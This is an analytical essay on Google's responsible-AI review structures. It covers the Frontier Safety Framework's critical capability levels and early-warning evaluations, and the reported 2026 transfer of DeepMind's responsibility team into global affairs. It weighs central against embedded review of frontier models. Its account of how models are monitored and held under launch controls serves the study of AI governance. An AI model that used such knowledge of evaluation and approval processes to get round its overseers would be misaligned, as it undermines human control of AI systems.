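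AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind model that predicts the structure of molecules, is an exception. It could help biologists develop drugs but might also help someone make a biological weapon. DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts during AlphaFold's development. Its assessment covered the likelihood and impact of possible harms and benefits, and compared the model with databases and tools scientists already had. A council of senior internal experts then gave feedback. This process is very close to an old AI Principles review, so Google had not abandoned the method.

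The case studies in both later reports describe work that went ahead, and none resembles the 2018 refusal to sell facial recognition. The split does not explain this change, because the examples for 2023 had also gone ahead. The most restricted of these was a service that translated videos and altered the speakers' lips to match, which reviewers at first approved only for research and education.

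The 2025 report partly explains who could stop a launch. Google describes "leadership reviews", in which executives with expertise in responsible AI examine the evidence "before making a launch decision". These reviewers had more formal power than the Responsible Innovation team, which had mostly given advice. Google does not say which part of the company they came from, or whether they were also responsible for the products they reviewed. Neither later report mentions the Advanced Technology Review Council, which used to decide the hardest cases.

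In the 2026 report, Google separates model approvals from application approvals. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models. Applications pass through the company's launch software, "centralized expert risk reviews" and several forums for particular kinds of application. Senior managers and Alphabet board members on the newer AGI Futures Council advise on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, but Google does not give the council a role in approving launches.

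Richardson also introduced the 2026 report in a post with Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president for responsibility. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Richardson and King (2026) wrote that responsible development was now "fully embedded" in how Google builds products and does research. This seems to mean that checks take place throughout a project, and it does not show that the reviewers work for product managers. Applications still face central review, but the forum that approves models belongs to the lab that builds them.

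## The 2026 DeepMind transfer and the choice between central and embedded review

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team was about three times the size of the one Google broke up in 2024, most of whose members had gone to the same division. The move was part of a wider reorganisation due in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

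Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs*, notes that Erin Woo, the Journal's reporter, reviewed the internal email announcing the change. The other accounts summarise the Journal's report, so their agreement adds little evidence. The plan itself is fairly certain, because Google gave the Journal a statement defending it. Whether Google carried it out on schedule is less certain, because the detailed accounts date from before the move and the company does not appear to have confirmed it since.

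### What the team tests and why its members objected

The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, explains how the company handles the most severe of these risks. It defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. There are separate levels for weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and models that could greatly speed up AI research.

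Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time to find out what a determined person could get from it. Google also sets an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, experts work out how close it is to the critical level and Google prepares a response. If the model reaches that level, someone has to judge whether the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

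Google repeats parts of this work as the model changes. After a round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, the company checks whether the new version differs enough to need another full assessment. Evaluators therefore need to know what the developers changed and when.

Members of the team feared losing some of this knowledge. They told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of the Gemini developers' work. That could make it harder to ask the right research questions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. A few may have preferred a research lab to a policy division, but the requests suggest that the objections went beyond complaints on a message board.

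Google responded that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This addresses a worry about scattered expertise, but Google's response left out how people in global affairs would keep up with a model under development in another division.

An anonymous summary, Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, adds that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, and that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay in the lab. No stronger source confirms either detail. If both are right, the team could still run its tests, and DeepMind would still have its own safety staff. But computing power is more useful for testing an existing model than for learning that the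 developers plan to train the next one differently.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists new and updated cards from after the planned date, including one for Gemini 4 Argon that the lab updated on 13 October. The public documentation therefore continued, but a published card can't show whether evaluators saw the model later than they would have before.

### Closer to the models, then further away

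In April 2024 Pichai moved the responsible AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. He wrote that he was changing how these teams worked "at crucial points in the development cycle". In 2026 Google justified a move in the other direction by saying it would bring the responsibility teams closer to one another.

The two reasons don't strictly contradict each other. Google had already used the second one in January 2024, when it sent the Responsible Innovation team's staff to Trust and Safety, so it consolidated some reviewers and embedded others within the same few months. The 2026 transfer extends the January decision and seems to reverse part of the April one. How much it reverses depends on how many of the former Research staff were among the 90, which nobody has reported.

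Google could have argued that conditions had changed by 2026, though it has not done so publicly. By then it had written thresholds and standard tests, and a team can run a standard test from almost anywhere. This argument would better support moving the weapons testing than moving the research on chatbot users, where the team is still working out what to look for.

The lab's leadership had also changed. In early August, Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app. "We have to accelerate all this work," Pichai told staff in a note. His note and one from Hassabis appear in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, and neither mentions the responsibility team. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes a lab under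 strain, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that some employees thought the once-independent DeepMind was losing still more ground within Google.

Given this background, the transfer may have protected the evaluators, who would otherwise have worked in a lab whose new head had orders to go faster. Or Google may have moved people who could slow the lab down to a place where they had less influence over it. The public evidence doesn't strongly favour either explanation. Google was also folding much of DeepMind into the rest of the company, so the transfer may just have been part of that reorganisation.

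DeepMind also had policy interests. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, oversees its legal, public policy and frontier safety and governance teams, according to *Tom Lue*, a biography on a Stanford website. At least some of DeepMind's safety staff therefore already shared a boss with its policy staff, though it is unclear whether the responsibility team ever reported to him.

### The case for central review

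A central team sees cases from across the company, so it can treat similar products alike. Suppose Search and the Gemini app each had their own reviewers, and both products added a voice companion running on the same model. One reviewer might require a reminder to take a break after an hour, while the other might require nothing. A lonely user's protection would then depend on which product they opened. A central team could spot the mismatch and write a company-wide rule, as Google did for synthetic speech.

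The people who write a general rule may not know the product well. Google, for example, banned all pictures of people in Imagen, then relaxed the ban after its researchers ran tests. A defender of central review can fairly reply that it was right to start with a strict rule and loosen it when somebody produced evidence. Still, the episode suggests that central reviewers depend on technical staff to tell them when a rule is stricter than necessary.

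The other main argument for central review is that it distances reviewers from launch pressure. A reviewer who doesn't work for the product's manager has less to lose by annoying that manager. The Bard dispute weakens this argument, because distance from the product team gave central reviewers little protection once the launch had become a priority across Google.

Global affairs also has a conflict of interest. Google's profile *Kent Walker* describes the division's president as overseeing the company's engagement with governments. Suppose the division's lobbyists are due to argue against mandatory testing in a week, and evaluators find that a new model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The finding would be important to the legislators but embarrassing to the lobbyists, who would answer to the same president as the evaluators.

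Global affairs, however, has good reason to want bad news early, because it does not build Gemini and its lawyers and policy staff would have to explain any disaster to regulators. The danger lies more in how the news is handled afterwards, so much depends on whether evaluators can send their findings to the people who approve launches without a policy executive editing them first.

### The case for embedded review

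People who work beside the developers hear about a risky choice while it is still easy to change. If an evaluator learns before training that a dataset contains detailed instructions for making toxins, the developers can remove them. If the evaluator finds out a week before release, the practical choices may be to add a filter or delay the release, and a delay is much harder to get approved.

Assessing some risks also requires knowledge that outsiders rarely have. Google says that, in addition to formal tests, it may use information about how much its own research has accelerated to judge whether a model could speed up AI research dangerously. An evaluator in another division could ask for that information, but would first have to know it existed.

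The failure of Gemini's image generator partly supports this argument, since someone involved in the fine-tuning had a better chance of noticing the errors than a reviewer who saw only the finished product. But Google's developers worked most closely with the model and still released it. Working close to a model helps only if a person's job is to look for problems and other people listen when they find one.

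Embedded reviewers may also grow too close to the team they review, because they share its deadlines and successes and its managers may decide their promotions. The last members of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had plenty of access because they worked alongside the developers of the Bing chatbot, but they appeared to have little power.

Google Cloud's reviewers also worked inside the business, but they had a formal vote and used it to stop the credit-scoring deal. This suggests that the vote mattered more than where in the company the reviewers worked, though one publicised case is weak evidence.

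Research on ethics staff points to difficulties that neither central nor embedded review removes. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around launches, and to express their concerns in the metrics those companies used to set goals and reward people. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from the knowledge and relationships their work depended on. The researchers concluded that individuals took on considerable personal risk when they raised problems, especially those from marginalised backgrounds.

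Interviews like these can explain how a problem arises better than they can measure how common it is, and people with frustrating jobs may be more willing to talk. Still, the finding about reorganisations fits Google closely. Most of the Responsible Innovation team moved twice between 2022 and 2024. Anyone who came to DeepMind from Google Research in 2024 and then left with the responsibility team would have changed divisions twice in about two and a half years. Even if each move made sense on its own, staff would have had to keep learning whom to call when they found something wrong.

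### What the two labels leave out

"Central" and "embedded" describe which part of a company reviewers belong to. People who argue over the labels are often arguing about other arrangements, which a company can change without moving its reviewers.

An evaluator can work among Gemini's engineers every day but report to a manager outside the lab, who sets the evaluator's pay. This would preserve much of the access that the DeepMind staff feared losing and some of the independence that central review is supposed to provide. The evaluator might still come to sympathise with the engineers, but the engineers' boss could not punish the evaluator for an unwelcome result.

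Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies the three-lines model from risk management to AI companies. Developers are responsible for the risks they create, specialist risk staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check that both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board. A company using this model would need both embedded and central reviewers. The model's weakness is that each group may be less careful because it assumes another will catch mistakes.

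Google also gave an outside evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, early access to Gemini 3, and obtained assessments from independent firms including Apollo Research. These evaluators were further from the launch team than anyone in global affairs, so Google could give early access to its own staff in another division if managers wanted to. Outsiders with temporary access would still miss the casual conversations in which a developer mentions next month's plans.

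Whether a review is mandatory matters as much as who conducts it. The Responsible Innovation team had limited influence over products whose developers never had to consult it. Google's framework now calls for an assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, though the company may skip it for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. This requirement gives the weapons tests some protection wherever the testers work, but research on chatbot users has less. The framework covers harmful manipulation when someone might misuse a model to cause large-scale harm, and a person who slowly becomes dependent on a friendly chatbot doesn't fit that description well. Studies of such users rely more on curiosity and goodwill, so a move to another division could damage them without anyone breaking a rule.

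As of February 2026, a forum inside DeepMind approved new models and so had the power to block a launch. If Google kept that forum after September, the responsibility team would send its results back to the lab it had just left. The team might gain some independence in how it tested models, but people inside DeepMind would still decide what to do about the results.

Those people have considerable discretion. Google acknowledges that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it may consider what other publicly available models can already do when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 novices in 100 can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure using a search engine, 30 can do it with a rival's public chatbot, and 34 can do it with a new Gemini model. Gemini adds 24 successes compared with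 the search engine but only 4 compared with the rival's chatbot. Even if evaluators measured everything correctly, the forum could approve the model because it preferred the second comparison. That comparison has some merit, since holding back Gemini would not remove the rival's chatbot, but if every company reasoned this way, each could justify matching the least careful company.

An evaluator who thinks the forum has made a serious mistake needs somewhere to take the objection. The AGI Futures Council includes members of Alphabet's board, but Google's description of it mentions no channel for objections to a particular launch. Schuett's auditors would give evaluators a route to the board that bypasses the managers who approved the model.

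Employees without such a route have tried campaigning. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to US Department of Homeland Security agencies, and then from signing a military AI deal the writer considered unethical. The writer wanted the company's ethics commitments to "hold under pressure". A campaign can draw attention to a question that many employees already care about, but it is a poor way to handle a disputed biological risk test, whose details may be too dangerous to circulate.

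Going public is even harder. In November 2026, DeepMind employees challenged contract clauses that restrict criticism of the company for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) also reports growing frustration among the London staff. Google said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires. The older agreements remain in dispute. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but a former evaluator with an old contract who wanted to criticise a launch decision might have to rely on Google's word that it would not enforce the clause.
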